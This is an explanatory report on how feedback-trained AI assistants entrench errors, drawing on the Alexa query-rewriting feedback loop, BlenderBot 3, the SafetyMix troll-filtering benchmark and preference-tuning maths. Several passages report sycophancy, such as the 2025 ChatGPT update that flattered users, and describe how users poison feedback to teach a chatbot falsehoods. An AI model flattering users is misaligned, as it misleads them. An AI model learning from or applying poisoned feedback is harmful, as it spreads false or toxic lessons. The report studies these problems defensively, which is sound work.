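# How AI assistants that learn from user feedback entrench errors, and how well outlier detection, audits and resets work against it

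## How an assistant learns from its users after release

AI assistants such as the chatbot ChatGPT, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and the coding assistant in the editor Cursor are programs that carry out requests made in ordinary language. Many of them keep changing after release, because the developer trains them further on users' reactions or because the assistant keeps notes about its user. This often improves the assistant, but it can also make errors last. If people reward a wrong answer, or if software wrongly counts their reaction as a reward, the assistant gives that answer more often and so collects more reactions to it. An error is entrenched when it produces or attracts the feedback that keeps it in place.

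An assistant learns from its users through a feedback loop. A user makes a request and the assistant responds, choosing its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers on different days. The user then reacts, perhaps with a thumbs-down or by rephrasing the request. Software logs the reaction with the request and the answer, and turns it into a score. A training run or a memory system uses the score to change the assistant, and users then react to the changed assistant's answers. The assistant therefore partly produces the data it learns from, which is the main difference from training on a fixed collection of examples. One turn of the loop can take months or a couple of hours. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes large providers as gathering feedback from ordinary users and periodically updating their models with it.

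### Ratings and other reactions

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement by the user, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a written correction. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer reads as a judgement. *Feedback by Design* (2026) gives clicks, skips and time spent on an item as examples. With an assistant, implicit feedback can also include interrupting it, rephrasing a request or keeping a suggested edit.

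Users rarely give explicit feedback. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers had a language model judge the mood of each follow-up message, and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, with roughly seven complaints for every compliment. On a sample that two people labelled by hand, the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time.

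Ratings can instead be mostly positive. In data on Anthropic's assistant Claude, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 76% of ratings in October 2024 and 73% in November were thumbs-up, and warns that the users who give ratings are self-selected. The contrast proves little by itself because the products and their users differ, but a developer who relied on one kind of signal could easily get a lopsided picture.

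Neither kind of feedback measures whether the answer was right. A developer may be happy with code that contains a subtle mistake, as Nam and colleagues point out, or annoyed by a correct answer that is hard to follow. A complaint may also stem from a badly written request or from the assistant's refusal to help, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines both explanations.

### Where the lessons go

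An assistant's learned state is everything it has kept from its use, and it can be stored in three places. The first is the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, which hold most of what a language model can do. When a developer updates weights that all users share, a lesson from one person reaches everybody, and no single user can remove it.

A developer can instead keep separate weights for each user, usually in a small add-on called an adapter. Kongsilp (2026) tested this in *Learning through Discernment*, leaving the main model unchanged and training only the adapter each night. A bad lesson then affects only the user who gave it, but one user gives few reactions, so each has a large effect.

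Written memory does not change the model's weights. The system stores notes about the user, such as their job or preferred tone, and gives them to the model with later requests. People can read these notes, unlike the weights.

### How reactions become training

The standard method for turning human judgements into changes in an assistant's weights is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a form in which people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will pick. Under the usual formula, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring answer. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring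 ones more probable. Training also includes a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from its starting version. Without it, the assistant could drift towards kinds of answers that the reward model scores very inaccurately, or repeat a single high-scoring answer.

Training adjusts an assistant to increase a number called the reward signal. In a commercial assistant, this number can combine many measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and says that their relative weights shape the result. The April 2025 ChatGPT update, which flattered users, had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signal.

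RLHF is one kind of preference tuning, which is training that makes liked responses more probable and disliked ones less probable. Two simpler methods don't use a separate reward model. Both use a quantity r, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability before tuning. It starts at zero and rises as the assistant becomes more likely to give that answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs pairs of answers. For each pair, training reduces the loss

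−log σ( β · [ r(liked) − r(disliked) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the assistant keeps to its old version. The update pushes the liked answer up and the disliked one down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the assistant currently ranks the wrong way round.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced, works with single ratings. In its simplest form the loss is

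1 − σ( β · [ r − z ] ) for a liked answer, and 1 − σ( β · [ z − r ] ) for a disliked one

where z measures how far the assistant has drifted overall. Raising the probability of liked answers in a crude way also raises z, so training makes progress only by picking up what sets the liked answers apart.

KTO suits released products because a person who presses a thumb button has normally seen only one answer. Thumb ratings cost less to collect than comparisons and are more plentiful. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters (weights). On a 7-billion-parameter model, it still did so when they discarded up to 90% of the liked examples.

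The methods also differ in how they handle bad feedback. Under KTO, a rating has almost no effect if it strongly contradicts what the assistant has already learned. This is useful when the rating is a mistake, but it may also mean that a thumbs-up for the right answer does little once tuning has made that answer unlikely enough. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when users contradict each other, the ideal DPO result can favour the minority's preferred answer if the assistant favoured it strongly enough beforehand. For example, if 60% of users prefer answer A and β is 0.1, answer B still comes out ahead when the assistant originally favoured it by more than about 58 to 1. KTO, on its default settings, moves the assistant towards A in that situation.

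### The case for learning after release

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that reinforcement learning should continue for as long as a system is in use. They call the usual practice "train-then-fix", in which developers train a system, freeze it, watch it get worse as the world changes, and train it again. Some changes come from outside, as when programmers adopt new libraries. Developers and regulators also revise what they want from the system, and situations come up that no finite training could have covered. The system's own actions alter its surroundings too, for instance when a recommender keeps suggesting one kind of content and people's tastes shift towards it.

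Their main example among assistants is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a new version and collects users' reactions to it in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. After one update, Cursor Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. At the ride company Lyft, a system that learned continually how to match drivers with passengers brought in over $30 million of extra revenue a year. The Lyft result is more convincing because pickup times also improved. Cursor trains for something close to acceptance, so a higher acceptance rate is good evidence that the training does what it is designed to do, but weaker evidence that the code is better.

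The obvious objection to learning after release is safety, because a developer can thoroughly test a frozen system but not one that keeps changing. Behdin and colleagues reply that frozen systems also become unsafe as the world changes, and that human repairs carry their own risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version. They also concede that a faulty signal can corrupt learning, and limit their claim to systems whose measure of success "exists and can be trusted". Assistants that learn from users' reactions meet that condition only if those reactions are a reliable measure of success.

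### Where errors come from

Collecting more feedback tends to cancel out random errors, such as a mistaken tap or a hurried reading of a good answer, but it does not cancel out biases that many users share. If most people rate agreement above accuracy, more ratings will teach the assistant more firmly to agree. This leads to sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

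People introduce other errors deliberately through poisoned feedback, which is meant to teach the assistant something false or harmful. Hillel and colleagues showed that an attacker needs no access beyond writing prompts and rating answers. The assistant's own behaviour can also distort the feedback it receives, as happened with Alexa's automatic corrections of what users had said. This kind of error comes from the feedback loop itself, and is a downside of systems changing their surroundings, which Behdin and colleagues discuss.

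### Entrenchment by chance

An answer can become dominant without any bias or malice. Suppose an assistant has two equally good answers to a question, and each starts with one like. The assistant chooses which answer to show at random, with probability proportional to its likes, and an answer gains one like each time it is shown. This is Pólya's urn, a classic model in probability theory, with likes in place of coloured balls.

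The first showing is equally likely to go to A or B. If it goes to A, A then has two of the three likes and a two-thirds chance of appearing next. After two showings, A has three, two or one of the four likes, each with probability 1/3. Likewise, after 100 showings, A is equally likely to have gained any number of likes from 0 to 100. In the long run, A's share settles at a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) sets out this result and its many variants. A and B each have a one-in-four chance of ending with more than 75% of the showings, so there is a one-in-two chance that one of these equally good answers does.

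Early luck largely determines the outcome. The first like raises the winner's share from 50% to 67%, while the thousandth changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Economists call this effect "lock-in".

The model leaves out dislikes and differences in quality, among other things. If users like A more often than B, A's share eventually approaches 100%, but this can take a very long time. If A earns a like on 90% of its showings and B on 80%, a formula in Pemantle's survey implies that B's chance of appearing shrinks roughly as the number of showings to the power −1/9, a factor that is still about 0.2 after a million showings. The answer people like more also need not be the more accurate one. In the urn model, the answer that isn't shown gets no credit. If each showing adds even a little to that answer as well, say one like for every thousand, the shares eventually return to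 half and half. If the assistant instead favours the leader more than in proportion to its likes, one answer's share approaches 100%.

Language-model training can come closer to that last outcome. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, studied reinforcement learning on problems where a program checks the answers and every correct answer earns the same reward. Answers that the model happens to produce more often get more updates, which makes them even more frequent. In a toy version with three correct answers that started out equally likely, training converged on one of them, and which one was arbitrary. Once an answer becomes so rare that a typical batch of samples does not include it, training has almost no way to bring it back. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that two common training methods, without a drift penalty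 and with small enough steps, end up on a single answer with probability 1. These results concern automatic checks, and feedback from real users is less uniform, but the mechanism requires only that several answers earn the same reward.

Kongsilp's experiment shows an assistant learning a wrong lesson through a full cycle of use, feedback and training. The assistant, a small language model, made 30 attempts a day to buy things in a simulated shop, and a simulated customer reacted to each one. A separate model used these reactions to select which attempts became lessons for that night's training. When lessons were selected by the true outcome instead, the assistant's exam score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. But the model that read the reactions sometimes mistook politeness for success. It gave the top score to an attempt in which a customer who wanted loafers got nothing, thanked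 the assistant warmly for trying and left.

Of 20 runs with some version of the reading model, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended the two weeks with scores of 3 or less. Among the other thirteen, only one finished below 28, and it had never learned anything. The early lessons caused the damage, much as early likes do in the urn. A collapsed shopper had stopped buying, so it produced only more failures to learn from. A stricter version of the reading model misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints, down from 15.8%. But it also accepted fewer genuine approvals, which left about two lessons a day, and the four runs that escaped collapse declined to scores between 9 and 22 by day 60, for reasons Kongsilp could not establish. The users were simulated and the skill mostly consisted of completing the purchase, so the rates will not carry over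 to commercial assistants.

Developers and users have three main defences against such errors. Outlier detection finds feedback, or users, that differ enough from the rest for the developer to remove them or give them less weight. In an audit, people carry out a planned examination of the assistant's behaviour or training data, sometimes with the help of software. In a reset, a user deletes some or all of what the assistant has learned about them. If a developer instead returns to an earlier saved version of the model, that is a rollback.

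## Alexa's automatic corrections and the feedback they distorted

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa sometimes mishears people. Someone who asks for the band Imagine Dragons may hear that Alexa can't find "maj and dragons". Some users then give up, while others repeat the request more clearly or reword it, which reveals what they meant the first time. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon used these reactions to correct other people's requests automatically.

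Engineers call Alexa's automatic corrections query rewriting. Alexa first turns speech into text, and a second program then works out what the user wants. Between these steps, Amazon's system looks up the text in a table and, if the table lists a replacement, passes that on instead. "Play maj and dragons" becomes "play imagine dragons", and the user hears the right music. Alexa doesn't ask for confirmation, because the engineers thought that asking before every correction would itself annoy users. The table also covers requests that Alexa transcribes correctly but misinterprets. For example, it turns "don't ever play that song again" into "thumbs down this song", which Alexa can act on.

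Alexa therefore stored what it learned this way in a table that all users shared, not in a model's weights. Amazon could delete a single bad rewrite without retraining anything, but until it did, the rewrite affected everyone who made that request.

### How the system chose a rewrite

Every day, the system processed three months of anonymized logs from millions of customers. It split them into sessions, which were runs of requests to one device with no gap longer than 45 seconds. It reduced each request to an interpretation consisting of the subject area, the action and any names. "Play Despicable Me" and "put on Despicable Me" had the same interpretation, so the system could pool what happened after each.

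Ponnusamy and colleagues modelled the sessions as an absorbing Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, including some "absorbing" states that the process never leaves once it enters. Each interpretation is a state, and the two absorbing states are success and failure. A session ends in failure if the user tells Alexa to stop and asks for nothing more, or gives up after Alexa fails to carry out the request. All other sessions count as successes. This definition is generous, since it includes sessions in which the user got the wrong song and didn't object.

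In one example, users wanted the album "Despicable Me" but Alexa heard a request for a song called "stickable me". Four things happened next, each a quarter of the time. Users made the same request again, asked for songs from "stickable me", asked for the album "stickable me", or gave up. Everyone who asked for the songs or the album then tried once more, and this time Alexa understood and played the right album. If x is the probability that a session starting with the misheard request ends in success, then

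x = ¼x + ¼ + ¼

where the first term stands for the users who are back where they started. This gives x = 2/3. The misheard request never succeeded by itself, so the system learned to replace it with "play despicable me".

In general, the system gives each possible replacement t for a request s the score

score(t) = N(s, t) × P(success | t)

where N(s, t) is the average number of times that a session starting with s reaches t, and P(success | t) is the probability that the session ends in success right after t. To get N, the system adds up the probabilities of reaching t in no steps, one step, two steps and so on. If the matrix Q holds the one-step probabilities, the sum is I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹. There were about a million interpretations, too many to do this exactly, so the engineers followed each chain for at most five steps. The system picks the t with the highest score, and leaves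 the request alone if that is s itself.

The score equals the probability that a session starting with s ends successfully with t as its last request. That is usually a good guide to what people wanted, but they sometimes settle for something else. Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* describes customers who can't get Alexa to play a song and often fall back on the same hit, which the system may then learn to play instead. Ponnusamy and colleagues found that the system had rewritten "play carter five by lil wayne" as a request for "carter four". At first Alexa didn't have the newer album, so people asked for the older one, and the rewrite remained after the newer album became available.

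### How well it worked

Human annotators checked 5,679 of the rewrites and judged 93.4% of them accurate. A neural network that the team trained on users' rephrasings was accurate on 55.2% of the same requests. One reason for the difference was that the Markov chain could leave a request unchanged, whereas the network might alter requests that already worked.

Amazon then ran an A/B test, comparing Alexa in live use with and without the rewrites. Over more than two weeks, the rewrites reduced defects by over 30% on average. A defect is an exchange that a separate model, which scores every exchange, rated as leaving the user dissatisfied. Three months after the launch, 11.8 rewrites made things significantly better for every one that made them significantly worse. This win-loss ratio leaves out rewrites with no clear effect and gives rare and common rewrites equal weight.

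Amazon Science called this "a trade-off worth making", which seems right if Amazon also finds and removes the harmful rewrites. Sarikaya, who directed applied science for Alexa AI, gave a lower ratio of 8.5 correct rewrites to each incorrect one in a 2022 talk, *Why ambient computing needs self-learning*. Sarikaya did not explain the difference, and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

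### Credit for the wrong request

Two years after the first paper, *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) reported that the rewrites were distorting the feedback the system learned from. Its example is the song "Team" by Lorde, which Alexa often heard as "theme". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "play theme" gives users what they want 30% of the time and "play team by lorde" does so 90% of the time. The system learns to replace the first request with the second.

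Once the rewrite was in use, 90 out of every 100 people who made the request were satisfied. The original model used only the user's request and the session's outcome, not the rewrite in between, so it attributed all 90 successes to "play theme". Alexa now appeared to handle that request well, so the system dropped the rewrite. Success fell back to 30%, users began rephrasing again, and once enough failures had built up, the system relearned the rewrite. Ponnusamy and colleagues describe the result as an unstable system that oscillates.

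The swings can be long if the system learns from months of data. Suppose it drops the rewrite when the recorded success rate of "play theme" rises above 50% and restores it when the rate falls below 50%. (The real system compares scores and has no fixed threshold.) With a 90-day record and the same number of requests each day, 30 days of rewriting raise the recorded rate from 30% to 50%, and the system drops the rewrite. After about 60 more days, the days with the rewrite start to leave the record, the rate falls, and the system restores the rewrite. Users get the correction for one month in three and succeed 50% of the time on average, compared with 90% if the system had kept the rewrite.

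A simple solution is to record the rewrite as if the user had said it, but this works only when the rewrite is good. In the logs, "play theme" is then always followed by "play team by lorde", which is credited with the 90 successes, so Alexa keeps the rewrite. Now suppose that "play la da dee" works 90% of the time when Alexa leaves it alone, and that a faulty rewrite turns it into "play lady", which satisfies only 30% of the people who ask. In the logs, 100 people ask for "La Da Dee" and then appear to ask for "Lady". Because Alexa never tries the original request, it has no recorded successes, and the system treats it as defective even though it would usually work.

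To get their song, users have to find words that the rewrite doesn't cover, such as "play la da dee by cody simpson". Ponnusamy and colleagues warn that the system will recover from this slowly, or not at all. The rewrite directly entrenches itself by preventing the successes that would show it to be unnecessary.

Outlier detection would probably have missed both faults. The users were honest and reacted as most people would, and the system already ignored patterns that came from too few customers. The feedback was accurate, but the system attached it to the wrong request.

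### Weighting each rewrite by the chance that it helps

To fix this, Ponnusamy and colleagues weighted each rewrite by how strongly the evidence suggests that it helps. The system compares exchanges where Alexa used the rewrite with those where it left the request alone. From the successes and failures in each group, it calculates α, the probability that rewriting has the higher success rate. If the rewrite succeeded in 9 of 10 cases and the original request in 3 of 10, α is 99.6%, assuming that all success rates were equally likely beforehand. If the results are reversed, α is 0.4%.

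The system then counts each rewritten exchange along two paths. One runs from the user's request through the rewrite to whatever happened next, and the other goes directly from the request to the same outcome. On the first path, the step to the rewrite has weight α and the step after it has weight β = αρ, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the spelling and sound of the rewrite and of the user's next request. This factor is meant to lower β when the user seems to be trying again. The direct path has weight 1 − αβ. A rewrite that clearly helps therefore keeps the credit for its successes, and one that clearly does harm has almost no influence on what the system learns about the original request.

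When there is enough data, the system bases α on the individual customer's history. Otherwise it uses all customers' history, and if that is also too sparse, it relies on how well similar changes, such as adding an artist's name, have worked.

All of this requires Alexa to sometimes leave the request unchanged. *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues, describes tests in which Amazon withheld the rewrite in 2% of the cases where the system would have used one. Those users got worse answers on average, but their reactions show how well the original request works without a rewrite.

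Amazon retrained both the old and the new model on fresh feedback and tested them repeatedly on labelled examples. The old model got worse at choosing rewrites over time, while the new one improved. This is good evidence that the fault was real and that more feedback did not fix it.

Amazon then ran an A/B test of the new system, which it retrained daily, for nearly six weeks in 11 locales and six languages. The new system produced fewer defects than the old one, with reductions ranging from 22.73% in German to 31.22% in French, and 25.78% in English. Some of this may be due to a second change Amazon made at the same time. When Alexa had to ask a question before it could act, the new system condensed the whole exchange into a single request, which made the exchange easier to learn from.

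The offline tests suggest that the repair mattered more than the condensed exchanges. The tests measured how well each version identified requests that needed rewriting, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The repair alone raised the score by 0.55, the condensed exchanges alone by 0.26, and the two together by 0.58.

All the defect figures depend on the model that judges whether users were satisfied. Liu and colleagues compared such a model with human annotators on a sample of 20,000 exchanges. Rewriting reduced defects by 19.8% according to the model and 17.1% according to the annotators, so the model slightly overstated the benefit. A more serious concern is that Amazon also used an automatic judge of this kind to calculate α. If that judge consistently mistakes some kind of failure for success, the system will learn from those failures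 as if they were successes, and the A/B test will count the result as an improvement.

### When a popular rewrite stops working

Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge that, even with their repair, the system is slow to drop a widely used rewrite that suddenly breaks, perhaps because a song is no longer available. Because the rewrite has a long record of success, the system may need about as much negative feedback to drop it as it had previously received positive feedback.

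Suppose a rewrite has 9,000 successes and 1,000 failures, a success rate of 90%. If it then fails every time, its recorded rate drops to 50% only after another 8,000 failures (9,000 successes in 18,000 attempts). At 1,000 requests a day, that takes eight days. A rewrite with 90 successes and 10 failures would need only 80 more failures, so the most popular rewrites, which can annoy the most people, are also the hardest to remove. The model learned from about 90 days of logs, so old successes did drop out, but only after about three months.

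In 2022, Ponnusamy and colleagues suggested giving recent feedback more weight but had not yet done so. For example, the system could halve the weight of each outcome every day. With steady traffic, a rewrite's long-standing success rate of 90% would then fall to 50% after about 20 hours of constant failure, however many earlier successes it had. But the system would have less evidence to use, so its estimates would be noisier. This would be a particular problem for unusual requests, because Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge that the system already has so little data on them that it has trouble settling on a rewrite.

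### Faster checks on bad rewrites

In the meantime, Amazon relied on separate checks that ran more often than the main model. *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the 2020 paper, describes one that re-examined every rewrite every four hours. It compared how often users were dissatisfied with and without the rewrite, and blocked the rewrite if it did significantly worse. In the Lil Wayne case, the check would at first have kept the rewrite to the older album. Once Alexa had the newer album and the original request began to succeed, the check would have removed the rewrite.

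Many rewrites were too rare to compare directly, so the check predicted dissatisfaction from features such as the subject area and the names in the request. This let evidence about one rewrite count towards similar ones. For example, "play the a. b. c. song" had come up only once as a rewrite, but "play the song a. b. c.", which has the same interpretation, had come up about 3,000 times. The predictions were fairly weak. Given one exchange that went badly and one that went well, the two prediction models ranked them correctly 66% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

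The check missed most of the bad rewrites. Annotators judged about 6.4% of 921 random rewrites to be bad, and the check removed about 12.9% of the bad ones. Of 152 rewrites it marked for removal, 113, or 74.3%, really were bad. At these rates, a table of 10,000 rewrites would contain about 640 bad ones, and the check would remove about 83 of them, along with 29 good ones, and leave about 557. Ponnusamy and colleagues point out that the results would be better if rewrites were weighted by how often people used them, since the check has the most data on common requests. Amazon also had people annotate a sample of Alexa's traffic every week, which could reveal errors that the automatic judge missed.

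Liu and colleagues describe a later check that learned from each exchange instead of waiting for a scheduled run. It treats the original request, each proposed rewrite and the option of asking the user as competing choices, and counts the successes and failures of each. For every new request, it randomly draws a plausible success rate for each choice based on those counts, then takes the choice with the highest rate. A choice with little data has a wide range of plausible rates, so its draw is sometimes the highest and it gets tried. This helps with the "La Da Dee" problem because the system can keep trying the original request and recording whether it succeeds.

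The method doesn't fully solve the problem of the broken rewrite. In its published form, it gives all past outcomes equal weight, so 9,000 old successes would slow it down too. Liu and colleagues give the example of a new hit that shares its title with an older song and becomes popular overnight. A check that updates after every exchange starts reacting sooner, but it still takes longer to change its choice when the old record is larger.

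### From the old Alexa to Alexa+

In 2022, Sarikaya announced a multiyear effort to develop Alexa's models mainly from users' reactions instead of human labels. Alexa's speech recognition was already learning from live data in close to real time without human labelling, according to Amazon Science's *reMARS revisited*. Liu and colleagues found that when an exchange had gone wrong, about 93% of the feedback was implicit. Another 4.5% came from answers to Alexa's questions, such as whether it had understood correctly, and 2.5% from comments that users volunteered.

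Amazon has since rebuilt the assistant around large language models as Alexa+, which was free for all Prime members by October 2026, as Hively (2026) reported in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. In a 2025 conference talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the Amazon engineer Luu Tran called the change a complete rearchitecture. Tran's team had tried to fix bugs by adding more and more examples to the model's instructions, but found that accuracy eventually fell. Some examples contradicted each other, and a fix for controlling the lights could make Alexa worse at playing music. These corrections came from engineers rather than users, but they also caused new errors as they accumulated.

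Most of what Amazon has said about how Alexa+ learns from users concerns what it remembers for each person. Amazon's help page *Conversations with Alexa+* says that if Alexa plays the wrong song, users need to correct it only once, and it will then remember whether they meant "Hello" by Adele or by Lionel Richie. It is unclear whether Amazon still pools rephrasings from millions of people, or uses them to train the new language models.

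A personal memory of this kind is easier to change than a huge shared record, because one correction is enough. But if Alexa mishears the correction, or a visitor makes it, the household may get the wrong "Hello" until somebody corrects it again.

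## BlenderBot 3 and the detection of users who teach a chatbot badly

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and other offensive messages. In a statement that week, Peter Lee of Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who exploited a weakness in Tay. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Lee did not describe the weakness, so it is unclear how much of the abuse Tay had learned from users and how much it was repeating on request.

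Six years later, Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website, partly so that it could learn from its users. The chatbot had 175 billion parameters, could search the internet and stored notes on its conversations. Any adult in the United States could talk to it, give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and choose a reason for disliking it. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) called this continual learning, but they planned to retrain the model in large batches, not after every conversation. They expected some users to teach it falsehoods or toxic language and warned that no method would detect all of these users, so any retrained model would need a safety study before release.

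BlenderBot 3 went online on 5 August 2022 and began making offensive remarks almost at once. Fortune (2022) described a weekend of controversy. In a note added to the launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, reported that Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations and that users had flagged 0.11% of the chatbot's replies as inappropriate. Meta had not yet retrained the model on these conversations, so the public had not taught it the remarks. But the next version could learn from the people who had provoked them, even though all users had to agree not to provoke offensive remarks intentionally.

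### What users wrote and how they rated replies

Shuster and colleagues had paid online workers judge a sample of users' messages. The workers rated 31% of the messages as poor and called 42% of those rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of the sample. Most of the other poor messages were off-topic or made no sense. People who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another, so a user's record might help predict the quality of their next message.

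Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. A small advertised trial before the launch had attracted far fewer hostile users than the public site did after the press coverage, when many people wanted to discuss divisive politics or Meta's chief executive. The share of conversations that count as adversarial also depends on the threshold used. Safety software flagged more than 5% of the messages in 26% of conversations, and more than 1% of the messages in 47%.

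But rude users may still have rated replies honestly. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had liked and 76.6% of those that users had not rated, so a like was weak evidence that a reply was good. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%, a slightly larger gap.

Dislikes were harder to interpret. Across all conversations, crowdworkers approved of about half of the replies that users disliked, including 38% of those users called off-topic and 53% of those they called nonsensical. Some of these users may have been malicious, but people also disagree in good faith about small talk, and a user knows better than a crowdworker what they wanted from the conversation.

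### A benchmark with seven kinds of user

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a benchmark for testing ways to find bad teachers. Its task is simpler than training a chatbot. Simulated users supply messages and label each one safe or unsafe, and a classifier with 128 million parameters learns from the labels. Ju and colleagues knew which labels were wrong because they started with messages that crowdworkers had already labelled and added the errors themselves.

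There are seven types of user. Helpers submit ordinary messages and label them correctly. Ordinary trolls submit the same kind of message but give the wrong label 80% of the time. Master trolls mislabel just as often, but they submit difficult messages, such as an insult that contains no swear words. Lazy trolls mostly label at random. Safe trolls mark everything as safe, and unsafe trolls mark everything as unsafe. Gaslight trolls submit only difficult unsafe messages and mark them all as safe.

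In each test, half of the users were helpers and the other half were trolls of one type. The training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user, because the task would have been too easy with more. Ju and colleagues tested the classifier on 900 safe and 100 unsafe messages with correct labels. They averaged its error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so a classifier that labeled every message safe would have an error rate of 50%, even though 90% of its labels would be correct.

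### Judging a label by the user's other labels

Most of the filters start by using cross-validation to find labels that the rest of the data contradicts. The software splits the training messages into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. This works only if most of the labels are right. With ordinary trolls, about 40% of the labels are wrong (half of the users give wrong labels 80% of the time), so the correct labels still outnumber the wrong ones. If most labels were wrong in the same way, the models would learn the trolls' labels and the filters would treat the honest users as outliers.

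The simplest filter removes every message whose label disagrees with the prediction. Ju and colleagues also tried keeping the message and reversing its label. A per-user filter calculates the share of a user's labels that disagree with the predictions, and removes everything the user submitted if that share is above a threshold. The combined filter removes those users, then the remaining users' suspicious messages.

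Judging users by all their messages helps because a prediction about one message is unreliable. Suppose the predictions are right 75% of the time. They will then disagree with 25% of a helper's labels and 65% of an ordinary troll's. A filter that removes every label that disagrees with the prediction will remove a quarter of the helpers' labels. If each user has ten messages and the filter instead removes users with at least five disagreements, it will remove about 8% of the helpers and 91% of the trolls.

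The calculation assumes that the prediction errors are independent. A helper who writes in an unusual dialect, or always about the same sensitive subject, might trigger the same error repeatedly and have all their feedback discarded. The method also needs a fairly long record of ratings from each user. On the BlenderBot site, only 19% of conversations contained any ratings, and those that did had about 2.5 each. With three ratings per user and a threshold of two disagreements, the same filter would remove 16% of the helpers and catch only 72% of the trolls. An attacker could therefore easily escape it by giving very few ratings, though detectors for poisoned preference pairs use other signs.

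Ju and colleagues' final method gives each message a trust score instead of passing a single verdict on the user. If y is the user's label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and p is the predicted probability that the message is unsafe, the label's own trust is

f = y·p + (1 − y)·(1 − p)

which is simply the probability that the model gives to the user's label. The full score is

score = α·f + (1 − α)·g

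where g is the average trust of the same user's other labels and α sets how much the message's own trust counts. The filter removes messages that score below a threshold.

If α and the threshold are both 0.5, the filter keeps a helper's doubtful label with a trust of 0.4 when their other labels average 0.9, because the score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. It removes a troll's plausible label with a trust of 0.6 when their other labels average 0.3, because the score is 0.45. Scoring each message alone against the same threshold would have removed the helper's label and kept the troll's.

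### How well the filters worked

The table gives the classifier's error rate after training. The last column is for an ideal filter that knows which labels are wrong.

| Other half of the users | No filter | Remove messages | Remove users | Remove users and messages | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpers | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
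| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined filter did best or tied for best against the first five types of troll. With ordinary trolls, it reduced the error rate from 31% to 12%, compared with 8% for perfect removal. Removing whole users worked less well than removing single messages, probably because trolls label some messages correctly and a classifier with so few examples needs those too. Reversing suspicious labels gave an error rate of 23%, worse than removing them. When every user was honest, filtering raised the error rate by 0 to 2 percentage points.

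The combined filter got these results despite removing many correct labels. With ordinary trolls, it caught 83% of the wrong labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were wrong. If about 80 of the 200 labels are wrong, the filter removes roughly 66 wrong labels and 57 correct ones, leaving about 77 labels, 14 of them wrong. The share of wrong labels falls from 40% to 18%, but the filter also removes nearly half of the correct labels.

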